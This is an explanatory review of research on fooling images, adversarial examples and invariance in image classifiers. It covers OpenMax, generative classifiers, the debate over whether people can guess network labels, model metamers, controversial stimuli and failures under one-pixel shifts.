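"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" reports a test of AlexNet on 50,000 ordinary photographs, 15,000 photographs from categories it had not learned, and 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network, and 3,450 more than softmax with the best confidence threshold. The unmodified network misclassifies all 30,000 images that have no correct label, so rejecting exactly those images would have added 30,000 correct results.

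OpenMax's partial success bears on what networks treat as the same, because a fooling image and a photograph can get the same label and confidence but produce different patterns of scores. In those cases, the network has detected a difference that its answer does not show.

However, an attacker can remove that difference. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, took two of the patterned images and two patches of noise, all of which OpenMax had labelled "unknown". For every class, they altered each picture slightly so that its scores matched the average for that class. OpenMax then gave the intended label for 94.7% to 98.2% of the classes, depending on the picture. A "none of these" answer therefore catches many existing fooling images, but attackers can still make new ones that it misses.

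### Whether generative classifiers are harder to fool

Nguyen and colleagues predicted that *generative* models would be harder to fool because they also learn p(X), the probability of the image itself. A classifier could lower its confidence whenever p(X) is low, as it would be for static. The researchers could not test this in 2014 because no generative model worked well enough on ImageNet.

Tests of later models cast doubt on this use of p(X). In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10. It assigned 3.46 bits per pixel value to new CIFAR-10 images and only 2.39 to pictures of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so the model gave house numbers a higher probability than new images of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model did the same. According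 to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. Patterned fooling images are often simple, so some might also receive a high p(X).

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) had more success in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* by training one network to classify images and model p(X) at the same time. Given a CIFAR-10 image and a photo of a house number, the network gave the CIFAR-10 image a higher p(X) 67% of the time, compared with 5% for Glow. But a standard classifier's confidence was higher for the CIFAR-10 image 93% of the time.

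Another approach is to learn what each class looks like, written p(X|y), and choose the class under which the image is most probable. Schott and colleagues built such a classifier for MNIST, with a separate generative model for each digit. Given a new image, the classifier searches for the closest digit each model can produce. It reached 99.0% accuracy, and the search from noise found no unrecognisable images that it classified with high confidence.

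This is the most direct support for the prediction, but the classifier needed a change to how it calculates confidence. Suppose an image has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under "3" and 10⁻²⁴ under each other digit. The image doesn't look like any digit, but "3" is 10,000 times as probable as any alternative, so the confidence in "3" is 99.9%. Schott and colleagues therefore added a small constant to every value before comparing them. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, each digit in the example gets about 10%. They justified this by assuming that people would spread their answers evenly over the classes, an assumption other researchers have since tested. Adding the constant to standard convolutional networks did not help with unrecognisable images, so the constant alone is not enough. The method also scales poorly, and an early version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

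Text-to-image models later made generative classification possible for larger pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023). They added noise to a test image and had the model remove it once for each class, using a prompt that named the class, such as "A bad photo of a dog". The model's answer was the class whose reconstruction came closest to the original.

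When shape and texture pointed to different classes, Imagen followed the shape in 99% of the cases where it chose either, compared with 96% for people and 21% for a standard ResNet-50. After correcting for accuracy, it also made errors on the same images as people more often than any earlier model, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50. Part of the preference for shape may come from training on noisy images, because a ResNet-50 trained and tested with similar noise followed the shape 78% of the time. However, that network's errors were no more like people's than the standard ResNet-50's were, with a score of 0.18.

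These results make generative classifiers look more humanlike, but they do not test Nguyen and colleagues' prediction. The test images were distorted or stylised pictures of real objects, and the classifier still had to choose one of the classes offered. Jaini and colleagues came closest to testing images without the named object when they used pictures such as a rock in which people see a face. When prompted to reconstruct a face, the models put it where people see it.

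Newer evidence on unfamiliar pictures is mixed. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers perform better when test images differ from the training images, but require an impractical amount of computation. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), by contrast, adding snow or a cartoon style lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 points for a diffusion classifier and only 7 for a vision transformer.

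### Chat models that can answer freely

The multimodal chat models of 2025 and 2026 have no fixed list of labels, so they could describe a fooling image as an abstract pattern, but no one seems to have tested them directly on such images. The closest evidence comes from pictures of real things, and it suggests that letting a model answer freely does not make its confidence reliable. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested three older models, including GPT-4 Vision, on increasingly corrupted pictures. In one example, the stated confidence fell as the picture got worse but remained too high.

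Attackers can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes such an attack on four models, which raises their confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in correct ones. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) that commercial models can also sound confident when a perturbation has misled them about the subject of a picture.

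## Whether people can guess a network's labels for adversarial images

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that one can produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" that a network classifies with near certainty. They did not test this on people, and many of their patterned images contain clues to the label. So Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out the labels. They concluded that human intuition predicts a network's mistakes better than researchers had assumed. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five new experiments. They concluded that people agree with networks only weakly, and mostly because they make educated guesses from features such as colour.

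### Eight guessing experiments

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture but sometimes "gives surprising answers". Participants then looked at pictures that had produced such answers and guessed what the machine had called each one. In all, 1,800 people took part online, with a separate group for each experiment.

In the table, average agreement is the share of choices that matched the network's label, and the last column is the share of participants who scored above chance. Zhou and Firestone reported the last column for every experiment but the average only for the first. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the other averages.

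| Images | Choice | Chance level | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| The same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| 8 images of static | Which image fits a given label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
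| 100 altered digits | The nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| 106 computer-rendered objects with a misleading texture | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

People might choose a network's label over a random one because of colour alone, such as "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a round golden blob. In the second experiment, Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the blob. Agreement with AlexNet's first choice fell but stayed above chance, and they inferred that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images.

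In a test closer to a network's task, people chose from all 48 labels at once. The network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% for random answers.

In the "What is this?" version, participants heard nothing about a machine and chose the label they would give the picture if they had to pick one. This version was useful because people might predict a machine's mistakes without sharing them. Average agreement hardly changed, so participants probably picked the best-fitting label in both versions. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post based on the same data, also raises this possibility. If so, the experiments compare how people and networks label the same picture, but reveal little about people's insight into machines.

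The other image sets are less informative. The patches of noise sometimes looked like small versions of the target object, as their creators had noted, so people could recognise them. With the altered digits, according to the blog post, "8" was the most common answer whatever digit the network had chosen. The images of static often contained a small, faint object near the centre. Participants got better at matching the static images to labels over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone attribute to practice. According to the blog post, participants may have ruled out images they had already used. But this could help only someone who recognised some of the images, because a guesser who never repeats an image still averages one match in eight.

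### What counting participants hides

With 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone counted participants as above chance if they matched the network on at least two of 48images. They also counted half of those who matched on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network under this rule. A participant with two matches also counts the same as one with 48.

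The average participant in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on just under five images, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of the images. The 88% and 90% figures are therefore good evidence that agreement was not zero, but they do not measure how strong it was.

Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. In the "What is this?" version, Dujmović and colleagues found that a majority of participants gave the network's label for only one image, which was evolved for "chainlink fence" and looks like one, so it is hardly a fooling image. The network's label was clearly the most popular answer for only eight images, and answers for most of the others were spread widely over the options. On average, the network's label was the tenth most popular answer.

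The blog post instead counted participants who were *reliably* above chance. With two labels per image, that meant matching the network on about 32 of 48 images, which fewer than 3% of random guessers would do. 81.2% of participants met this standard when the alternative was a random label, but only 31.3% did when it was the network's second choice. So the agreement in the first experiment was widespread, but much of it depended on the alternative being easy to reject.

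### Changing the labels and the images

Dujmović and colleagues then tested what the agreement depends on, with about 200 people in each of five experiments.

For the first, they took ten of the 48 patterned images and offered four labels for each. One group of participants chose between the network's label and three random ones. The other group chose between the network's label and three for objects that share a visible feature with the image. For example, the network labelled an image containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can include such a curve. Participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar, where chance is 25%. The network had chosen its label from all 1000 ImageNet labels with more than 99% confidence.

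The second experiment varied the image and kept the alternatives random. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. New participants then labelled either the best or the worst images. Average agreement with the network was two standard deviations of individual scores above chance for the best images and about one below chance for the worst. In an example from Dujmović and colleagues, 75% of participants chose "tile roof" for one image evolved for that class, but only about 17% chose it for another. The network was equally confident about the best and worst images, so it must have responded to something in the worst ones that people either did not see or did not associate with the class.

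In the third experiment, participants chose among ten labels for images evolved on ImageNet or MNIST networks, in both the patterned and the static style. Agreement was 26% for the ImageNet images, compared with 10% expected by chance. For the MNIST images it was 13.5% in the patterned style and 10.4% in the static style. Dujmović and colleagues attribute much of the small excess over chance for patterned digits to participants' preference for answering "0" or "1". Perhaps people do worse on the MNIST images because a digit has no typical colour or texture for the algorithm to reproduce.

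In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, an earlier report of this work, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) also asked participants to rate their confidence. The ratings were far below the networks' average of 99.6%. Agreement on the ten patterned ImageNet images ranged from 5% to 59%.

How the images are produced also matters. In their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and adjusted them along the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. Participants saw three of these images with five photographs of the class, and picked the image that matched. They scored at chance (33.3%) for both networks, and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image. In Zhou and Firestone's test, by contrast, participants had matched evolved static to labels at more than twice the chance rate.

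The fifth experiment answered an objection from the paper's reviewers. Low agreement between people and one network means little if two networks would disagree just as much, and some images made to mislead one network do not mislead another. Dujmović and colleagues therefore chose 20 evolved images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, with a median confidence of 92.6%. Any two of the networks agreed more than 90% of the time. People again scored well above chance when the alternative labels were random, but with visually similar alternatives they scored slightly below the chance level of 25%, even though the networks agreed with one another.

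This test was somewhat biased against agreement. One of the researchers had first removed images that simply looked like their class, and the similar alternatives were based on labels that 20 other people had suggested. That makes a low score less surprising, but it also means that people who were asked for their own labels came up with alternatives that fitted at least as well as the network's.

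### Firestone's reply

Firestone reviewed the critique for *eLife*, which published his comments with replies from Dujmović and colleagues. He argued that he and Zhou had set out only to refute the claim that the images are *totally* unrecognisable. He wrote that if 95% of the people on a diet lose weight, the diet cannot be totally ineffective, however little each person loses. Counting participants is a reasonable method for that purpose. Average agreement was also above chance in all eight of the original experiments.

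He also objected to how the new experiments chose their materials. Zhou and Firestone had used the images shown in Nguyen and colleagues' paper and chosen the alternative labels at random. Dujmović and colleagues chose alternative labels that they found plausible, and other people found them plausible too. Even so, 28.5% is significantly above 25%. Zhou and Firestone had already said that an algorithm may produce some images that people can decipher and some that they cannot.

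Dujmović and colleagues accepted that choosing the labels by eye was risky, and did not claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1000 labels. They considered the size of the drop in agreement more important. They also pointed out that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images are possible, which the gradient-made static confirms. They added that the 2019 paper makes a stronger claim than Firestone's summary of it does. The paper describes the agreement as "surprisingly universal" and attributes it to more than superficial resemblance.

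The evidence for that stronger claim is the experiment with the network's second choice, but it has a weakness. AlexNet was usually more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice had less than 1% confidence and may not have tempted people. The average agreement of 61.6% suggests that people can sometimes make finer distinctions, but not that they generally make the same ones as the network.

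The two sides still disagree about the static images on which people scored at chance. Firestone thinks that human eyes may be unable to pick up the relevant patterns, in which case the result reveals little about how people recognise objects. Zhou and Firestone had said the same of tiny perturbations, and doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a panda photograph altered to make a network label it "gibbon". Dujmović and colleagues reply that limited eyesight cannot be the main explanation for fooling images in general, because the same algorithm produced some images that people could decipher and some that they could not. Firestone accepts this for the patterned images. The argument is less convincing for the static images, because the change that made a network confident may have been much fainter than the random pixels around it.

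Zhou and Firestone also conjectured that people will tend to judge that an attack's images resemble the target class if the attack makes visible changes, transfers between systems, and fools a system that recognises ordinary images as well as people do. They call this conjecture "knowable noise". The fifth experiment comes closest to testing it. When the alternatives were random, people favoured the label that the networks shared, as the conjecture predicts. But an image can resemble a class more than a random alternative while resembling it only slightly.

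### A group of classes for people, one class for the network

The same ability can produce both 74% agreement with the network when people choose between two labels and 10% agreement when they choose among 48. This could happen if, for 26 of the 48 images, a person can narrow the labels down to six that fit, including the network's, and has to guess on the other 22.

- With all 48 labels, the person matches the network on 26/6 + 22/48, or about 4.8 images, which is 10%.
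- With one random alternative, that alternative is among the other five fitting labels only 5/47 of the time. The person therefore matches on about 95% of the 26 images and half of the 22, or 74% overall.
- With three alternatives that all fit, the person can only guess and scores 25%.

The example uses numbers chosen to match the results, and real images vary more, but it shows why the choice of alternative labels matters so much. A fluorescent orange curve is enough for a person to reject "penguin" but not to choose "volcano" over "table lamp". People and networks thus share some features, but people can only use them to narrow the label to a group of classes, while the network uses them to pick a single class.

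Part of this contrast arises because researchers optimised the images for a network and not for people. Zhou and Firestone add that if participants' answers were treated as votes and put through a function like softmax, the most popular label could also get high confidence. That label matched the network's for six of the eight images of static. But with 48 labels and the patterned images, it matched for only a quarter of the images, so for most of them the same procedure would assign people high confidence in a different label.

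Zhou and Firestone do not think that participants truly recognised most of the images. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and a network's labels can't mark that difference. This kind of resemblance could explain why people accept "bagel" for a golden blob when they have to choose, but not why the network scores "bagel" so far above every other golden, round thing.

In the experiments with visually similar alternatives, two people agreed with each other more often than a person agreed with a network, so people's answers were not merely random where they differed from the network's. People seem to interpret these patterns in partly the same way, even when the networks agree on another label.

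## Images that networks and people group differently

A network that labels a patch of static "lion" gives the same label to two very different pictures, the static and a photo of a lion. Adversarial examples produce the opposite error, in which two nearly identical pictures get different labels. Researchers call a system invariant to a change if its response stays the same. For example, a person still says "cat" when the cat turns to the side or the light dims.

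### Excessive invariance

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described networks that are excessively invariant, meaning that they are insensitive to changes that matter to their task. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image changed so that people would label it differently but the network's response stays the same.

To find images that networks and people group differently, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that keeps all the information in an image until its last step. It turns the pixel values into equally many new numbers, uses the first 1000 as scores for the ImageNet labels, and ignores the rest. Because the new numbers still contain the whole image, the network can run backwards, from numbers to pixels. The researchers combined the scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran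 the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first, for all 1000 labels. The network classified ordinary photographs about as well as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. Gradient descent on the pixels produced similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary convolutional network.

Many images must share the same scores, because there are far more possible images than sets of 1000 scores. Surprisingly, images with the same scores include convincing pictures of entirely different objects. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual loss, which does little to make a network learn further features once a few predict the label well. They trained networks on MNIST digits with one extra pixel whose position gave away the label. A ResNet made no errors in training, but got 73.8% of new digits wrong when the pixel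 was missing. They then changed the loss to penalise information about the label in the ignored numbers. On the same test, this cut their own network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label for every change within the budget, which is a mistake if some of those changes alter what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that no budget avoids the problem, because the usual norms measure visible change poorly. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by 19 in the L2 norm, but random noise of the same size is barely visible. A network trained to ignore every change of that size would still label the pineapple a goldfinch. With a smaller training budget,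 the network might still change its label in response to meaningless changes of that size.

They tested this on MNIST, the only image set on which networks could withstand large perturbations. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar training image of a different digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to match, and changed the original towards it as far as a per-pixel limit allowed. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, 21% of the attacks succeeded. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand with a limit of 0.4, and 88% of those attacks succeeded.

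When automatic alterations within the 0.3 budget changed people's answers about a digit, a standard network agreed with people 33% of the time. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with that budget, never agreed with them. Schott and colleagues' generative classifier, which had resisted fooling images well, agreed 14% of the time. These percentages come from few images, but the pattern was consistent, and networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less.

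The most striking case is a network proven to label 87% of test digits correctly even when every pixel is changed by up to 0.4. Yet it agreed with people on only 12% of the digits altered by hand within that limit. The proof is sound, but it treats the original label as correct even after a 3 has become a 5. Such a network can still do well on ordinary digits because MNIST contains what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an "8" in MNIST and is hard to change within the limit, though it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general.

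This conflict concerns the labels a network gives. In the network's inner layers, adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect, making it harder to find different-looking images that produce the same activity.

### Model metamers

The best evidence about inner layers comes from model metamers, images that produce nearly the same activity in a network layer as another image. The term comes from colour vision, where different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same. Max-pooling gives a simple example in a network because it keeps only the largest value in each block. Blocks with the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6) both become 0.9, so later layers receive the same input from either one.

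Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) computed metamers for many networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*:

1. Run the network on a photograph and record the activity A of every unit in the chosen layer.
2. Start a new image from random noise, which produces activity A′ in the same layer.
3. Adjust its pixels over 24,000 steps of gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, leaving the network's weights fixed.
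4. Keep the image only if A′ matches A far better than the activities of two random photographs match, and if the network gives both images the same label.

If two images produce the same activations in one layer of a network, they also do so in every later layer, because later layers cannot recover differences that an earlier one discarded. The network can therefore only become more invariant from layer to layer.

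Participants saw each photograph or metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose among 16 categories such as bear, boat and clock. This test is lenient because a metamer can look quite unlike the original photograph and still pass, as long as people put it in the same category.

People easily recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resemble the original photograph. They recognised fewer from deeper layers, and for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise, their accuracy was close to chance (6.25%). The networks recognised these images as accurately as they did the photographs. The pattern held for all ten standard networks in the main experiments. It also held for four networks trained without labels, and for networks trained on restyled photographs to make them rely less on texture, so neither labels nor a preference for texture explains it. Feather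 and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that recognise spoken words, where metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognisable, though never as recognisable as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. The one that smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution had far more recognisable metamers. Feather said "we don't really know why" adversarial training helps, according to Neuroscience News' *Neural Networks' Unique Perceptions*.

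Robustness and recognisable metamers are different requirements, so a network can meet one without the other. A network is robust if it gives the same label to images that look the same to people. Its metamers are recognisable if people put images that the network treats as the same into one category. A robust network can still group static with photographs of bears.

### Why other networks fail on the same metamers

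Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 were generally unrecognisable to other networks as well as to people. Across 219 layers of various networks, the other networks largely recognised the same metamers that people did. Many of a standard network's invariances, meaning the changes to an image that it ignores, are therefore specific to that network, and Feather and colleagues call them "idiosyncratic invariances".

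One likely reason is that training determines only how a network responds to images like those it was trained on. Many sets of weights would label those photographs equally well but respond differently to other images, and each network ends up with one of these sets. Adversarial training seems to remove some of each network's peculiarities, since other networks also recognise the resulting metamers better. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching one image to several networks at once also made metamers more recognisable. Late-layer metamers of single networks, including a vision transformer, remained unrecognisable.

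People might also have idiosyncratic invariances, though nobody can compute a person's metamers to find out. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are inevitable in a system that recognises objects, because changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. The brain also might not discard differences as these networks do. For example, it might represent an object's identity separately from its pose, and so ignore pose when naming the object while still retaining information about it.

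Metamers match the activity of a whole layer, so they cover only a small part of the variation a network tolerates. Tausani and colleagues instead chose a single unit in the final layer, such as the one for "cup", and used an evolutionary algorithm to find images that kept its response high while differing as much as possible from a reference image. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing it in a middle layer's activity mostly changed texture and colour, and maximizing it in a deep layer's activity tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

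The robust network's advantage shrank with depth because people recognised its images less well from deeper layers, while the standard network's most recognisable images came from its deepest layer. This may apply only to networks trained with L2 budgets. For an L∞-trained network, recognisability stayed high or rose with depth, although other networks, not people, judged the images in that test. The algorithm also used an image generator trained on natural pictures, which may have kept it from finding stranger images that the networks would accept.

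### Controversial stimuli

Metamers show what one network ignores, but finding out which of two networks is closer to people requires images on which the networks disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced such images in *Controversial stimuli*. Each is computed to make two models give different labels. A search changes the pixels to raise the image's score, which in the simplest version is the lower of two probabilities, such as network A's for "7" and network B's for "3". At least one of the networks must be wrong about the final image, and the experimenter does not have to assume in advance what the right answer is.

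Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 820 images, most of which nine MNIST models disagreed about. Sixty other people did the same for CIFAR-10 classes and seven models. People usually recognised nothing in the images that two standard networks disagreed about. Schott and colleagues' generative classifier best predicted people's ratings on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor was Grathwohl and colleagues' network, which both classifies images and models their probability. On ordinary images alone, some standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than these models did. No model reached the human noise ceiling, which is how well other people's ratings predict one person's ratings.

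### Robust networks against one another

Reznik and colleagues applied the method to their four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. When earlier researchers computed pixels directly to make two robust networks disagree, people often could not recognise anything in the resulting images. Such images are a poor test of the boundary between "lion" and "frog", because the networks were not trained to handle pictures without objects. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched the outputs of BigGAN, a program trained to generate natural-looking images.

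BigGAN turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of two classes into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm varied these inputs to find pictures that one network confidently assigned to the first class and another network to the second. The eight classes were four animals, such as lions and tailed frogs, and four vehicles, such as race cars and container ships. The search produced three pictures for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, 1,008 in total.

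Sixty people each judged 168 images, and every image received ten judgments. Participants chose between two labels without a time limit and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Who predicted a person's choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images aimed at it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four, on images aimed at two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
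| 17 other robust networks, on all images (average) | 67.3% |
| One other person, on all images (average) | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people, on the images aimed at each network | 85.0% to 86.8% |

Ambiguous pictures do not explain the result in the first row. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, each network agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other people's answers predicted at least 92.6% of those choices.

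Part of that result follows from the design. The two networks give opposite answers to every image aimed at them, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. Their average agreement with people is therefore always 50%, even if both match people on nearly every ordinary photograph. The design can still show whether one network matches people much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's preferences, with about as much variation as between real people. That network then scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images aimed at it. A network with humanlike boundaries would therefore have scored much higher than the others, and none of the four did.

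The 17 other networks give a better estimate of the gap, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the images. These networks agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Pairs of these networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they differed from one another about as much as from people. More accurate or more robust networks did not agree with people more often. But the images were chosen to make robust networks disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

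The results do not show that convolution in particular is the problem. When confidence was taken into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive match with people on the images aimed at them. The two transformers showed no reliable match, but the differences between the four networks were not significant.

Reznik and colleagues accept that robust networks share some human sensitivities, but argue that networks and people can still draw different boundaries between categories. They also list several limits of their study. All the networks were trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 4/255, so other kinds of robustness might give different results. The networks were pretrained and differed in both training and design, so differences in how well they agree with people cannot be attributed to architecture. The researchers also had only one trained copy of each network, so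 they could not separate the peculiarities of a design from those of a single copy.

Networks and people also draw category boundaries in different places on images that were not optimized to make them disagree. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to make 300 pictures that blend a duck and a rabbit in varying proportions. Eight ImageNet classifiers generally switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at a lower proportion of rabbit than people did. The difference was smaller for blends of elephants and rabbits. Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the difference between classifiers and people came from the classifiers' training or from something about the generated pictures. Convolutional networks and vision transformers placed the boundary in similar places.

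## Errors after small shifts, rotations and changes of viewpoint

A network can also change its answer without a specially computed perturbation. Shifting a picture by one pixel, rotating it slightly or photographing the object from an unusual angle is sometimes enough. A one-pixel shift is large by the usual norms because it alters almost every pixel value, but people hardly notice it.

### Why researchers expected convolution to ignore position

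Fukushima wrote that shifting a pattern would not affect the response of the last layer of his layered model, the ancestor of today's convolutional networks. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain why one might expect this. A filter slides over the whole image, so when the image moves, the filter's map of responses moves with it. Many networks end by averaging each map over all positions, and an average does not depend on where the values lie. Apart from effects at the edges, a network with only these two steps would give the same output for a picture and a shifted copy of it.

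Real networks also subsample, which means that they keep only some of the values in a map, such as every second one, to save computation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the problem with a single row of values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling takes the larger value of each pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one place to the left, with the first value moving to the end, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so max-pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average has doubled from 0.5 to 1, so averaging at the end of the network does not remove the effect of the shift.

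Max-pooling combines two operations. The first takes the larger value in each pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This row moves along with the input. The second keeps every other value, and this causes the error because the result depends on whether one starts with the first value or the second. Engineers call this kind of error aliasing. It also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second to follow them.

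The subsampling factors of a convolutional network's layers multiply. In InceptionResNetV2 their product is 60, so the network is exactly invariant only to shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one in 3,600 possible shifts.

### One-pixel shifts and photographers' habits

Azulay and Weiss tested how often a one-pixel shift changes a label by showing six convolutional networks two versions of each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. The six included two versions each of VGG16 and ResNet-50, from different software libraries. In one test, they took two square crops of each photograph, one pixel apart diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, put it on a black background and moved it by a pixel. They did not search for harmful shifts, but the top label still changed for 5% to 14% of the cropped pictures and 11%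 to 29% of the shrunken ones.

Subsampling makes the errors possible, but it also seems to matter a great deal that the shrunken pictures look unlike most of ImageNet. Standard training already uses randomly cropped copies of each photograph, so a network gets the same dog in many positions. But Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns to ignore shifts only for pictures similar to those it trained on, and photographers' habits keep that range narrow. Almost all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in centred close-ups of the face. Among ordinary crops, the chance of a changed label was close to zero for those that closely resembled training photographs and approached 30% for the least typical.

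People tolerate much larger shifts. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) cites Biederman and Cooper, who reported in 1991 that the priming effect of seeing an object does not depend on its position.

### Blurring, and designs that ignore shifts

The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur before subsampling. Zhang added a blur to max-pooling, between taking the maximum and subsampling, that replaces each value with a weighted average of itself (½) and its two neighbours (¼ each). In the example, the original row then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75 four times, so both average 0.75.

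With a somewhat wider blur, a ResNet-50 gave two randomly shifted versions of an ImageNet photograph the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%. Its accuracy also rose from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

Blurring before subsampling helps only modestly. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label of about 15% of shrunken pictures, which they attribute to the nonlinear steps that follow. Suppose that blurring and subsampling turn a spot into 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same spot one pixel over into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next unit passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. A small network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, but this approach takes too much computation for large images.

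*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a solution that needs less computation. The network keeps whichever set of samples has the largest values overall, instead of always keeping the same positions. In Zhang's example it would choose 1, 1, 1, 1 both times. The tests of this design used circular shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side comes back on the other. When a camera turns slightly, however, one column leaves the picture and a new one enters.

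### Newer networks and realistic shifts

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested networks on realistic shifts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping the object fully in view. The convolutional networks included AFC, which is provably unaffected by circular shifts. They also tested OpenCLIP, which learned to match two billion pictures with their captions, and DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels on a very large collection of images. The table gives the share of photographs for which at least one permitted shift changed the result. For the last column, each network had to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class.

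| Network | Label changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, up to 9 pixels | Most similar picture changes, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
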